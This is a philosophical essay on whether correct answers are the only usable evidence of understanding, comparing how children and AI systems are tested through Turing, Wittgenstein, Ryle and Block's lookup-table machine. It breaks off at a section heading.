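# Are correct answers the only practical evidence of understanding? How children and machines are tested

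## What is being claimed, and what "understanding" means here

Teachers usually find out whether a child understands arithmetic by setting problems and marking the answers. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems in much the same way, with fixed sets of questions called benchmarks. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much anyone can learn from the results, and about whether a machine's score means the same thing as a child's.

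Suppose a child and a computer program each attempt 20 addition sums and get 18 right. We can safely conclude that both can produce the right total for most sums of this kind, and that neither is guessing, since random numbers would almost never give 18 correct totals. But the score doesn't show how either of them got the answers. The child may have worked out every sum by adding the columns and carrying the tens, and made two mistakes. Or she may have memorised a sheet of sums the night before that was missing two of these. The program may contain a procedure for addition with a small fault in it, or a list of sums and totals that covers 18 of the 20.

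Three terms help to distinguish these possibilities. In a *behavioural test*, the examiner looks only at the questions or tasks set and the answers, actions or explanations given in response. The 20 sums are a behavioural test, and so is an oral examination in which the child describes her method, because her description is also a response. The *mechanism* is the internal process, in a brain or a program, that turns a question into an answer. A *lookup table* is a very simple mechanism, a stored list that pairs each question with its answer, so that nothing needs working out.

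The *scope* of a claim is the set of questions it covers, of which a test asks a few. "She can add two one-digit numbers" covers a hundred questions, and a teacher could ask them all. "She understands addition" covers an unlimited number. In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, the British education researcher Skemp (1976) described a boy who had learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the two given angles and subtracting the total from 180 degrees. He got ten questions right. He then used the same method for exterior angles, which lie outside the triangle between one side and the extension of the next, and got the next five wrong. His ten out of ten was an accurate measure of his skill with third angles, but a badly misleading one of his skill with the angles of triangles in general.

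### Evidence of understanding, or understanding itself

People who say that only the answers matter may be making either of two claims. The *evidential claim* is that correct answers are the only usable evidence of understanding, whatever understanding is. The stronger *constitutive claim* is that understanding a subject is just the ability to answer questions about it correctly.

For centuries doctors could recognise measles only by its symptoms, chiefly the fever and the rash, but the disease was distinct from its symptoms, and researchers eventually found the virus that causes it. Similarly, someone can think that a teacher has only a student's answers to go on, and also that understanding is distinct from the answers, which are evidence of it.

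It is easy to slide from one claim to the other, and the slide has a history in behaviourism, a family of views that ties psychology to observable conduct and was influential in the first half of the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, the demand for behavioural evidence is hardly controversial on its own, and arguably nobody can avoid it. The controversial doctrine is that mental states consist in behaviour. The entry calls the step between them "short" and in some ways appealing, partly because people learn words like "believe" and "desire" by attaching them to what others do in particular circumstances.

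Skemp imagined a pupil who has missed a lesson, so his teacher tells him to find the area of a rectangle by multiplying length by breadth. He completes the exercise. If told that he does not really understand, the pupil would object, "Look; I've got all these answers right." Skemp thought that the boy used "understanding" to mean getting the answers right, rather than something further that the answers proved, and that in this sense he did understand.

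Scholars have deliberately defended versions of the constitutive claim. The psychologist Edwin Boring (1923) made the bluntest related claim about testing people when he wrote, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a narrow starting definition that psychologists could extend after further observation. Among philosophers, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) recount in *Why We Care About Understanding*, Robert Brandom argues that a student of mathematics should not wait for an inner light but practise the moves until she masters them, because that mastery is the understanding. Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about.

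Queloz and Beckmann themselves distinguish understanding from competence. On their view, competence is what someone succeeds in doing, while understanding is a matter of how her mind is organised. They think people need the concept of understanding because they usually see little of anyone's past performance, often under routine conditions, and have to judge how that person will cope with something harder. If they are right, a teacher takes good answers as a sign of understanding, and then takes that understanding as a reason to expect good answers to new questions.

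Neither claim entails the other. The measles comparison shows how someone can accept the evidential claim and reject the constitutive one. The reverse is less obvious but also consistent. Suppose a researcher believes that understanding addition is just the ability to get sums right. She can still inspect the program, find a sound procedure for carrying tens, and take that as evidence that it will get right many sums she has never set.

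This distinction matters because different objections apply to different claims. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that gives sensible replies by retrieving all of them from storage. Such a machine is an argument against the constitutive claim, but it does little to show that an examiner could in practice obtain any evidence besides answers. Refuting the evidential claim would require a real case in which somebody looked at a mechanism and had good reason to change the verdict.

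### How understanding differs from rote knowledge

Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that understanding is more than memorised facts. A person can know that it is raining but know very little about why it rains or when it will stop. Philosophers commonly describe understanding as a grasp of how things connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of unfamiliar engines and anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others. The philosopher James Woodward emphasises this last ability, which he describes as being able to answer "what if things had been different?"

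The same marks of understanding apply to arithmetic. A pupil may know by heart that 7 × 8 = 56. If the 8 becomes a 9, a pupil who sees how multiplication works can add another 7 to get 63, while one who relies on memory needs to have memorised 7 × 9 as well.

Someone can also work out an answer, rather than recall a memorised one, and still lack understanding. Skemp separated "relational" understanding, knowing both what to do and why, from "instrumental" understanding, which he called "rules without reasons". A student teacher named Peter Burney suspected that his class had only the rules, and asked for the area of a field measuring 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The class answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it was not 300 square yards, they told him that area is always in square centimetres. The children were following a general procedure, which presumably worked in every exercise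 that gave both sides in centimetres, without knowing what it depended on.

Burney found this out by asking questions. An examiner can include connections, unfamiliar cases and "what if" problems in a behavioural test. So the agreement that understanding goes beyond rote knowledge does not count against the evidential claim, and mainly helps examiners choose which questions to ask.

### Two ways to predict a fall

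Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, devised an example that forces a choice between answers and mechanism. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed distances, one for a fall of one second, one for two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. The formula gives 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two and 44.1 after three. On a particular assessment LOOK-UP gives the correct distance for 83% of the inputs, and EQUATION for 76%.

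For times that appear in the table, LOOK-UP can be more accurate than the formula, because the formula leaves out air resistance. A real object falling through air covers somewhat less distance than the formula predicts, and the measured distances in the table already include that effect.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept both figures. Dr Benchmark thinks performance on the assessment is at least part of understanding, and so could credit LOOK-UP with the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence, and prefers EQUATION because its formula captures something about how the distances come about that the table leaves implicit at best. Running the assessment again would not settle their disagreement, because neither doubts the results.

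*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the argument over whether AI systems understand to differing assumptions about what understanding requires, more than to disagreement about the facts. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) cite a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*. The survey asked whether a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text) could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense if it learned from text alone, and 51% agreed while 49% disagreed. Because the question was about what is possible in principle, no benchmark score at the time could have settled it.

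Chen and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of account of understanding. On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. They trace this approach to some forms of behaviourism and to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. They note that one could also extend Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence by text conversation into an account of this kind. On a *model-based* account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how one quantity depends on another.

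Judging understanding by ability does not have to favour LOOK-UP. If Dr Benchmark asks both programs about a time missing from the table, such as 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, which is right or nearly so wherever air resistance is slight. LOOK-UP has no entry for that time and fails. This question tests *generalisation*, meaning correct performance on cases unlike those practised or trained on, and Dr Benchmark can use it to change the verdict without looking inside either program. If the examiner had drawn every question from times outside the table, LOOK-UP would have scored nothing, so the 83% and LOOK-UP's lead over EQUATION depend on the choice of questions.

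After the new question, the two scientists may agree that EQUATION understands and LOOK-UP does not, but for different reasons. Dr Benchmark considers the wider ability to be the understanding, while Dr Decode treats the answer for 2.5 seconds as a further clue to what is inside the program. They disagree again if they consider only times in the table and falls in which friction hardly matters, because the two programs can then give exactly the same answers. Dr Benchmark then has no reason to rank one above the other, but Dr Decode can still rank EQUATION higher because it contains the formula.

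Skemp compared a visitor who has learned a few fixed routes through a town with one who has a mental map of it. On the familiar routes, an onlooker would struggle to tell them apart. After one wrong turn, only the visitor with the map could work out another way.

Both accounts have difficulties. Someone who favors abilities must say how broad an ability the observed performance shows. If EQUATION does well at predicting falls in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. More tests will reduce this uncertainty but not quite eliminate it, which Chen and colleagues regard as one reason for looking inside the system. Someone who favors internal models must say which internal properties count, and what to conclude when those properties are present but don't guide performance. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but she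 kept misapplying it, most people would hesitate to say she understood it. A hybrid account would require both the right internal structure and the right performance.

Two optional requirements can be added to either account. The first concerns history. An image-recognition program may label a picture "class 949", and that label is connected to strawberries because people trained the program on pictures of strawberries. By this standard, LOOK-UP has something in its favor if its entries are real measurements, since they then come directly from falling objects. That might support a claim that it understands falls under the conditions measured, but hardly a claim that it understands gravity. Philosophers disagree about how much history matters. Jonathan Kvanvig has argued that a reader could come to understand a period from a history book full of errors if the reader's dyslexia happened to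 turn every error into a truth. Several other philosophers find this implausible.

The other requirement is experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who says her 13-year-old daughter has no idea yet what love is. She means that the girl has not had the experiences needed to understand the word, not that her vocabulary is wrong. Experience may well be necessary for understanding love or grief, but it seems unlikely to matter much for sums, and it gives no obvious way to choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

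Chen and colleagues endorse none of these accounts. They ask anyone who says that a system understands something to specify the system, the subject and the notion of understanding, and then to check that the evidence fits the claim. In the example of the 20 sums, "the program understands arithmetic" is too vague to assess. An examiner can test the claim that "the program, with no outside help, can add any two whole numbers of up to six digits", and a score of 18 out of 20 gives it some support if the sums were a fair sample of that range.

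### Three positions

People who hold the evidential claim say that correct answers are all anyone can check, in a child or a machine, so both should face the same kind of test. Others say that how an answer is produced also matters, so a child and a program with identical marks may differ in what they understand. Still others say that a school test works only because of what teachers already know about children, and that nobody can interpret a machine's marks the same way without comparable knowledge of machines.

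## The case that correct answers are the only usable evidence

People who defend the evidential claim usually start with children. A teacher who has watched a girl get a page of unfamiliar sums right, and heard her explain why she carried the tens, will say that the girl understands addition. The teacher says this without knowing anything about what happened in the girl's brain. Different authors supply different parts of the argument that follows, but the whole of it is short:

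1. We credit children with understanding on the strength of their answers.
2. We do so without inspecting their brains.
3. Anyone who holds machines to a different standard owes us a reason for the difference.
4. Nobody has given a reason that we can check.

Therefore, we should credit machines with understanding on the strength of their answers too.

This conclusion is about equal treatment. It doesn't establish that answers are the *only* usable evidence, because a teacher might have other evidence available and not use it. To reach that stronger conclusion, a defender has to strengthen premise 2 and claim that nothing we could learn by inspecting a brain or a program could change the verdict.

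Most objections are to a particular premise. Critics who say that a school test depends on what teachers already know about children reject premise 1, because they think teachers never relied on the answers alone. Children who reach right answers by wrong methods are also a problem for premise 1. Premise 2 would need revising if examining someone's brain ever gave good reason to change a judgment about what that person understood.

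Premise 4 has the most opponents. Some say the mechanism is the missing reason, and interpretability research, which tries to work out a trained model's mechanism from its internal activity, might let us check this reason. Others point out that a machine can memorise far more answers than a child, or that it may pass an exam and then fail at the work the exam selects people for. Premise 3 requires only consistency, and few people reject it outright.

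### Turing's oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator questions hidden players and must tell the machine from the human by their replies. One objection he answered came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a lecture the year before, Jefferson had refused to accept that a machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it had felt, "not by the chance fall of symbols".

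Turing replied with the problem of other minds. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. He wrote that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" rather than argue forever about whether others do. He expected most supporters of Jefferson's objection to abandon it rather than doubt that other people think.

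This argument works well against anyone who demands direct proof of inner understanding, since no child could provide it either. It is weaker against a critic who would accept ordinary evidence. A teacher has a brain much like the child's and learned to add in much the same way. These similarities are reasons to believe the child understands, and they don't apply to a machine. John Searle objected on different grounds in 1980, arguing that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

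Turing also pointed out that examiners already play a version of his game in the *viva voce*, or oral examination, when they try to discover whether a student really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined a viva for a machine whose sonnet begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

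Each question here depends on the answer before it, so a student who had only memorised a commentary on the poem would soon be unable to answer. The substitutions are also well chosen, because "spring" spoils only the metre and "winter" only the compliment. Turing contrasted this machine with one that contained a recording of somebody reading a sonnet and a switch to turn it on. Jefferson might dismiss the recording as "an easy contrivance", but Turing doubted that he would say the same of a machine that could keep giving answers this good.

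On premise 4, Turing suggested that people expected so little of machines because they were generalising from the ones they had seen, nearly all of which served one narrow purpose. He attributed many of those machines' limits to their very small storage. He also noticed that explaining how a machine might do something rarely impressed anyone, because people thought the method "really rather base". If he was right, some apparent reasons for doubting a machine are only disappointment at learning how it works.

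One of Turing's own examples, though, counts against the idea that answers are the only usable evidence. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He used the example to show that a system can follow laws that observers fail to find. But someone who read the program could work out every reply, which no practical amount of questioning would let them do.

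Turing considered the question whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and offered the game in its place. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he did not say that thinking consists in passing his test. His remark about the viva requires only the evidential claim, since examiners hold a viva to *discover* whether a student understands.

### How many correct steps are enough?

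An examiner holding a viva must at some point decide that she has heard enough. The best-known discussion of when that point comes is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher writes out the numbers from 0 to 9 and has a pupil copy them. The pupil may at first write digits at random, or make a systematic mistake such as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. Once he can write them correctly, the teacher shows him how the same digits recur in the units and then in the tens, and he continues the series by himself. Wittgenstein asks how far the pupil must go before the teacher can rightly say that he has mastered the system, and answers that "you cannot state a limit here". One success in a hundred attempts would be too few, but no particular number in the series marks the point at which the pupil begins to understand.

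Later in the book the same pupil learns to respond to orders like "+2", and the teacher tests him on numbers up to 1000. When she asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She protests, and he says that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 up to 3000. Starting from 0, that rule and the rule of always adding 2 give the same first 501 numbers, so a test that stopped at 1000 could not distinguish them. Testing up to a million would expose this pupil, but not one whose rule changed after a million.

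It is tempting to say that the difference must lie inside the pupil, in some state or process that produces his answers. Wittgenstein examines this with another series, 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. One person watching the numbers appear might try out formulas until he finds

aₙ = n² + n − 1

where n is the position in the series. The fourth number, for example, is 16 + 4 − 1 = 19. Another person might notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Somebody else might just say that he knows this one and continue it, with nothing in his mind beyond a feeling that it is easy. All three can go on, but no single process has taken place in all of them. The formula might also occur to a person who had no idea what to do with it.

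Even if he had found something that happened in every case of understanding, Wittgenstein asks, "why should that be the understanding?" He adds that thinking of the formula would entitle someone to say "Now I know how to go on" only if experience had connected it with actually going on. An inner process therefore counts as a sign of understanding because of what people then do. This is probably the best argument for strengthening premise 2. It shows that researchers need answers to find out which inner processes matter, but not that a process, once identified, could never tell them anything about a new case.

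Wittgenstein comes closest to this problem in his discussion of reading aloud. An untrained pupil makes a sound that happens to match the word on the page. A bystander says that the pupil is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil then gets more and more words right, until the teacher agrees that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, because what changed was his behaviour. He answers the objection that better knowledge of the brain would identify that word by asking what the objector actually knows about such things. People knew very little about them in the 1940s, but that is weak evidence about what anyone could ever learn.

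Wittgenstein also treats machines differently from his pupil. If a device turned marks into sounds as a pianola does, he writes, we could say that it began to read only after certain parts had been connected by wires, and so name the first word it read. A philosopher who uses the pupil to argue for treating machines just like children has to explain why this passage doesn't undermine the argument.

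The book also does not fully support the evidential claim. Wittgenstein says we are justified in saying that someone can go on by the circumstances, such as their having learned algebra and used such formulas before. A teacher who considers these circumstances is relying on more than the pupil's answers. Wittgenstein also calls the application "a criterion of understanding" rather than defining understanding as answering correctly. This ties understanding to correct answers more closely than a symptom such as a rash is tied to measles, but still allows that a pupil may perform well and turn out not to have understood.

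*Wittgenstein on Going On* (Ginsborg 2020) explains that philosophers disagree about what the example of the "+2" pupil shows. On one reading, which Ginsborg draws from Saul Kripke and Crispin Wright, any stretch of behaviour fits many different rules, and looking inward does not settle which one a person is following. Someone who finds the words "add two" in her mind can still ask what she meant by them for numbers she had never considered. An engineer who found something like a formula inside a program would presumably face the same difficulty. John McDowell, by contrast, thinks that a teacher can know that a pupil is adding two, because both take part in the practice of counting and adding. On his view, the puzzle arises only for an imagined observer outside that practice.

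Ginsborg objects to McDowell that the pupil is a child who is still learning. The child copies numbers and continues series before he has any rule to apply, and Ginsborg thinks this ability to "go on" helps explain how people come to grasp rules. If McDowell is right, premise 1 is safe, since good answers do entitle the teacher to her verdict. But she is entitled to it partly because she and the child share a practice, and a critic could use premise 4 to ask whether a machine shares it.

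### Ryle on skill

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) made a version of the constitutive claim. He wrote that when we describe people as exercising qualities of mind, we are referring to their overt acts and utterances, not to hidden episodes that cause them. According to Routledge's *Ryle, Gilbert (1900–76)* (2017), his views led to him being labelled a "logical behaviourist".

Ryle argued against the idea that an intelligent action is really two actions, private thinking followed by public doing. Suppose that a chess move is intelligent only if the player first consults the right maxim. A person can also consult maxims well or stupidly, since there are thousands to choose from. Consulting them intelligently would therefore require earlier intelligent thinking, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that what makes an action intelligent is how the person does it.

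The difficulty is that two people's actions can look identical. A clown trips exactly as a clumsy man does, and a parrot may repeat a joke at the right moment. Ryle agreed that a camera could not record the difference, but he denied that the difference was a secret event. The clown has a skill, which Ryle called "a disposition, or complex of dispositions", meaning a set of tendencies to act in certain ways in various circumstances. The clown would trip at a different moment if the children were looking elsewhere, and he would take care not to hurt himself.

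For the same reason, Ryle would not have equated understanding with a good mark. He observed that a circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly and a good clock keeps time, yet nobody calls either intelligent. He wrote, "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them." Someone with a skill is ready to notice and correct her lapses, improve on her successes and learn from other people's examples. A child who understands subtraction in this way would be suspicious if she took 8 from 23 and got 25. She could probably find the mistake in a classmate's work as well, but a page of sums tests only one of these tendencies.

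The argument from endless planning defeats only the theory that a prior act of *thinking* makes an action intelligent, because that act would have to be intelligent too. A physical mechanism needs no intelligence of its own, so the argument gives no reason to ignore the mechanism that produces a child's or a program's tendencies. Ryle's general approach still has followers in computer science, where Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham have defined understanding a subject by how well a system answers questions across the whole subject.

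### The argument applied to chatbots

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT has a mind in much the sense that people do. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells them it is Paris. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, that whatever knows things has beliefs, and they continue in this way to intentions and goals.

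Cappelen and Dever invent a sceptic called Adam, who asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and agrees that it has answered him, but denies that it knows the answer. They reply that testing students makes sense only if students' successful answers indicate what they know. They call it "special pleading" if Adam accepts another person's answer as evidence of knowledge but refuses Claude's without a reason for treating them differently. Their argument is nearly the same as premises 1 and 3.

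Cappelen and Dever support premise 2 with the example of Nora. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we have some Mandarin speakers talk to her. Nobody starts with a theory of what understanding is and then checks whether Nora fits it. That would be difficult, because linguists still disagree about what form the rules of a language take. On premise 4, Cappelen and Dever say that to give a satisfactory reason for denying that language models understand, the sceptic must identify a feature that people have, show that nothing could understand without it, and then show that language models lack it.

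They describe their case as "an argument from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics". If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't weaken that conclusion. In the same way, they say, Ned Block's imaginary machine with its stored replies shows only that good answers could mislead us, which we already knew. The comparison is fair as long as the innocent explanation is far-fetched. If it were an ordinary one, we would want to know more, and some people think memorisation is an ordinary explanation for a language model's answers.

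Cappelen and Dever also defend a weaker position than the full evidential claim. They hold that answers are strong evidence but that other evidence could outweigh them. In a footnote they allow that some creatures may have knowledge we could discover only by combining philosophical analysis with brain scans, though they doubt we will ever meet one. A reader could accept nearly all of this and still want to examine a machine's internal workings.

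Cappelen and Dever's defence of the starting observation is weaker. They say that people detect minds with well over 99% accuracy, and ask how often anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinking being. But people and refrigerators are easy cases, and success with them is little evidence that we can judge a system trained on vast amounts of human writing to produce more of it. They also consider ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that gave canned replies, but say it fooled people only briefly, whereas the public has now talked to language models at great length. This reply works only if a long conversation would eventually expose a system that didn't understand, which is part of what critics doubt.

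William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, is more sceptical about present machines but just as firm that they should be judged as people are, by what they say and do. "We don't say whether a human is Intelligent based on their internal processing," writes Rapaport (2026) in *Has AI Succeeded?*, where the capitalised word also covers thinking and understanding. He cites the language researchers Futrell and Mahowald, who noted in 2025 that linguists routinely infer what a speaker knows from the speaker's judgements about sentences, whatever the speaker is made of.

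Rapaport calls himself "a cognitive scientist, not a behaviorist". He accepts that internal processes exist and deserve study, but denies that the judge needs to know about them. He also does not equate understanding with good output. In his view, whether we take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, because the social and moral consequences follow from how we treat the machine.

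Much then depends on who is judging. Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who chat with a system and take its replies at face value, from incredulous ones, who probe for weaknesses. He was a credulous judge himself when a Google search led him to believe that the actor David Alan Grier was also a professor of science and technology policy. He was impressed until he discovered that they were two men with the same name. He thinks language models satisfy credulous judges but not incredulous ones, so someone can judge by output alone and still rate machines poorly.

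But Rapaport's list of what an incredulous judge should look for is hard to reconcile with that rule. He objects that when language models appear to draw inferences, they do so without a "reasoning module", and that they lack an explicit system for representing knowledge. A judge who saw only the output could not know either, so Rapaport seems to have let the mechanism count as evidence without meaning to.

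He also raises a problem for Turing's viva. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation, and it replied sensibly that the person had a woman's name. Rapaport asked how Fortnow knew that this was the real explanation and not just more plausible text. The same doubt applies to people, he adds, since some patients make up reasons for what they do after surgery to separate their brain hemispheres. An explanation in a viva is one more answer, which shows that the candidate can justify the line about the summer's day but not that this justification played any part in writing it.

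### Luck, copying and memory

Anyone who relies on answers as evidence has to deal with the fact that people can answer correctly without understanding. Luck is the easiest cause to handle, by asking more questions. A pupil who guesses at ten true-or-false questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so in a large enough school district somebody probably will. With twenty questions, the chance falls to about one in a million.

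Teachers separate desks to prevent copying, because asking more questions doesn't help if a pupil can copy those answers too. This precaution poses some difficulty for the claim that correct answers are the only usable evidence of understanding. If two pupils hand in identical papers, one written alone in a room and the other beside the best student in the class, any teacher would give the first more weight. The answers are the same, so she must be relying on what she knows about how each pupil got them. A defender of the claim can reply that the teacher need only give the second pupil another test in an empty room and mark that. But she would still be relying on more than the answers, because she has to know that the room was empty.

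Memorised answers are harder to rule out. Wittgenstein describes a man who pretends to read Cyrillic script by learning a Russian sentence by heart and reciting it while looking at the printed words. A different page would expose him, just as different sums would expose a child who had memorised a sheet of totals. The examiner therefore has to set questions whose answers the candidate hasn't memorised. With a child she can be fairly confident of doing so, because there are a trillion ways to pair two whole numbers of up to six digits, and no child has memorised more than a tiny fraction of their sums. With a machine trained on more text than anyone could read, she often can't tell which questions it has already seen.

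## The case that the way an answer is produced also counts

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that has a sensible reply stored for anything an examiner could type. An examiner who suspects a candidate of memorising can usually ask something new, but that would not work on this machine. Block argued that it would have no intelligence at all, however well it conversed.

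Block defended a doctrine he called *psychologism*, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the mechanism that produces it. Two systems could give the same answers to every question they were asked, or could have been asked, and one could still be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently. By "intelligent" Block meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument also applies to understanding, on the modest assumption that something without thought understands nothing.

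### Building a better behavioural definition

Block began by improving the view he wanted to refute. If intelligence is defined as passing Turing's test, the test can't be wrong, and it makes no sense to ask whether a machine passed by luck or whether an intelligent one failed because of a loose wire. Block therefore changed the definition to a *disposition* to pass, so that any single result could be wrong.

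The human judge is another weak point, because a judge might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or accept a mindless one. The chatbot ELIZA based many of its replies on key words such as "father" in what people typed, yet its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to let the nature of intelligence depend on how gullible judges are. He therefore dropped the judge and granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds, which he considered an enormous concession to behaviourism. Under this revised definition, a system is intelligent if it is disposed to reply sensibly to anything, including questions no examiner thinks to ask.

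Philosophers already had several objections to behavioural definitions of mental states, and Block checked whether they also refuted this one. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that a desire leads to particular behaviour only in combination with other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one you offer only if she realises what it is, and perhaps only if she doesn't mind owing you a favour. Hilary Putnam had imagined perfect actors who are in pain and never show it, and one can also imagine actors who show every sign of pain and feel none. A paralysed person can also be in pain without showing it.

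Block thought these objections were decisive for pain and desire but only partly successful for intelligence. They show that someone can be intelligent without being disposed to act intelligently, like a clever prisoner who plays dumb. Defining intelligence as a *capacity* to reply sensibly, rather than a disposition, avoids this problem. A capacity is what a system could do given suitable motives and working organs, so the prisoner has it, and so does a paralysed person. But the objections don't show that someone can act intelligently without being intelligent. It is easy to imagine someone faking pain perfectly, but much harder to imagine an unintelligent person faking intelligence perfectly on every subject, because doing so would seem to require intelligence.

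Block called the surviving definition the neo-Turing Test conception. On this view, intelligence, at least in conversation, is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks. This is a claim about what intelligence is, rather than how to detect it, and its scope is extremely wide. None of the older objections describes a system that has this capacity without being intelligent.

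### A machine that looks everything up

Block offered his machine as such a system. A typist can enter only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers could in principle list them all and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if he sat her at a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions.

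The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

Block also described a version that stores a branching tree, with one reply for each thing the judge might say at each point. Suppose the judge had two turns and only three possible remarks. The programmers would write three replies to the opening remarks. Any of the three remarks could follow each reply, so they would write nine more, and twelve stored replies would cover every conversation. A tree for ordinary English would be far too big to build, but the machine would use it in the same way.

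Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995) gives sample replies for this version, in which the aunt is called Bubbles. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the machine might reply that he should ask her nephew, the professor. If he then types a string of x's and y's, it replies that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. A programmer recognised the nonsense, remembered the nephew and made the small joke before the conversation began. The machine only appears to do these things when it finds the right place in its list.

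Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Yet it can reply sensibly to anything, so that ability isn't enough for intelligence. Unlike LOOK-UP, which had no entry for 2.5 seconds, this machine has no gap that questioning could reveal within the hour, and the programmers could in principle prepare it for a test of any fixed length. Block inferred that it must lack intelligence because of how it produces its replies.

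The machine also differs from a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only when an intelligent person at the other end hears the questions. The machine's programmers never hear the questions, and may all be dead before the test begins, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine.

Block argued that testing actions as well as words wouldn't expose the machine, because a robot could also run on stored responses. He imagined Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. Only a finite number of such series can occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each. Having such eyes is no reason to deny that the Martians are intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require unlimited input that no list could cover.

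### Which mechanisms count against a system

Many philosophers who weren't behaviourists still disliked judging a mind by its internal mechanism. Block quoted Michael Dummett, who wrote in 1976 that if a Martian learned a human language, or a robot behaved as a speaker does, we could attribute implicit knowledge of how the language works to it "with as much right as to a human speaker", however different its mechanism. Block took Dummett to mean that the mechanism matters only through its effects on what a system does or would do. Block rejected this view but thought it contained an important truth.

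Block imagined meeting Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. We trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Then Martian and human psychologists discover that the two species think in very different ways. For instance, one might draw inferences directly from sentences of ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation that makes the inferences simpler. Block said it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

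Psychologism can accept that more than one kind of mechanism is intelligent, because it requires only that at least one kind rules intelligence out. One child finds 38 + 47 by adding the columns and carrying, and another adds 40 and 47 and takes away 2. A teacher can likewise accept both methods and still object to a child who has only memorised the total.

Exactly what disqualifies Block's machine is less clear. His usual explanation is that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He compared it with Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves first against one and second against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so they are in effect playing each other. We can't judge from his moves how well he plays. But in a footnote Block denied that borrowing is the fundamental problem. The machine would be just as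 unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it without any programmers, because it would still do only the most elementary kind of processing.

Block thought that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and wished he could say more about it. He pointed out that if a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. This is a fair defence of his counterexample, but it gives little help in examining a program that is neither a plain list nor much like a person. He also doubted that all the unintelligent systems that could pass the test share some interesting kind of processing. For example, a robot might contain a description of your psychology and use it to calculate what you would say. Block suspected that the robot would not be thinking, although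 it would be doing much more than looking things up.

### Attempts to save the behavioural definition

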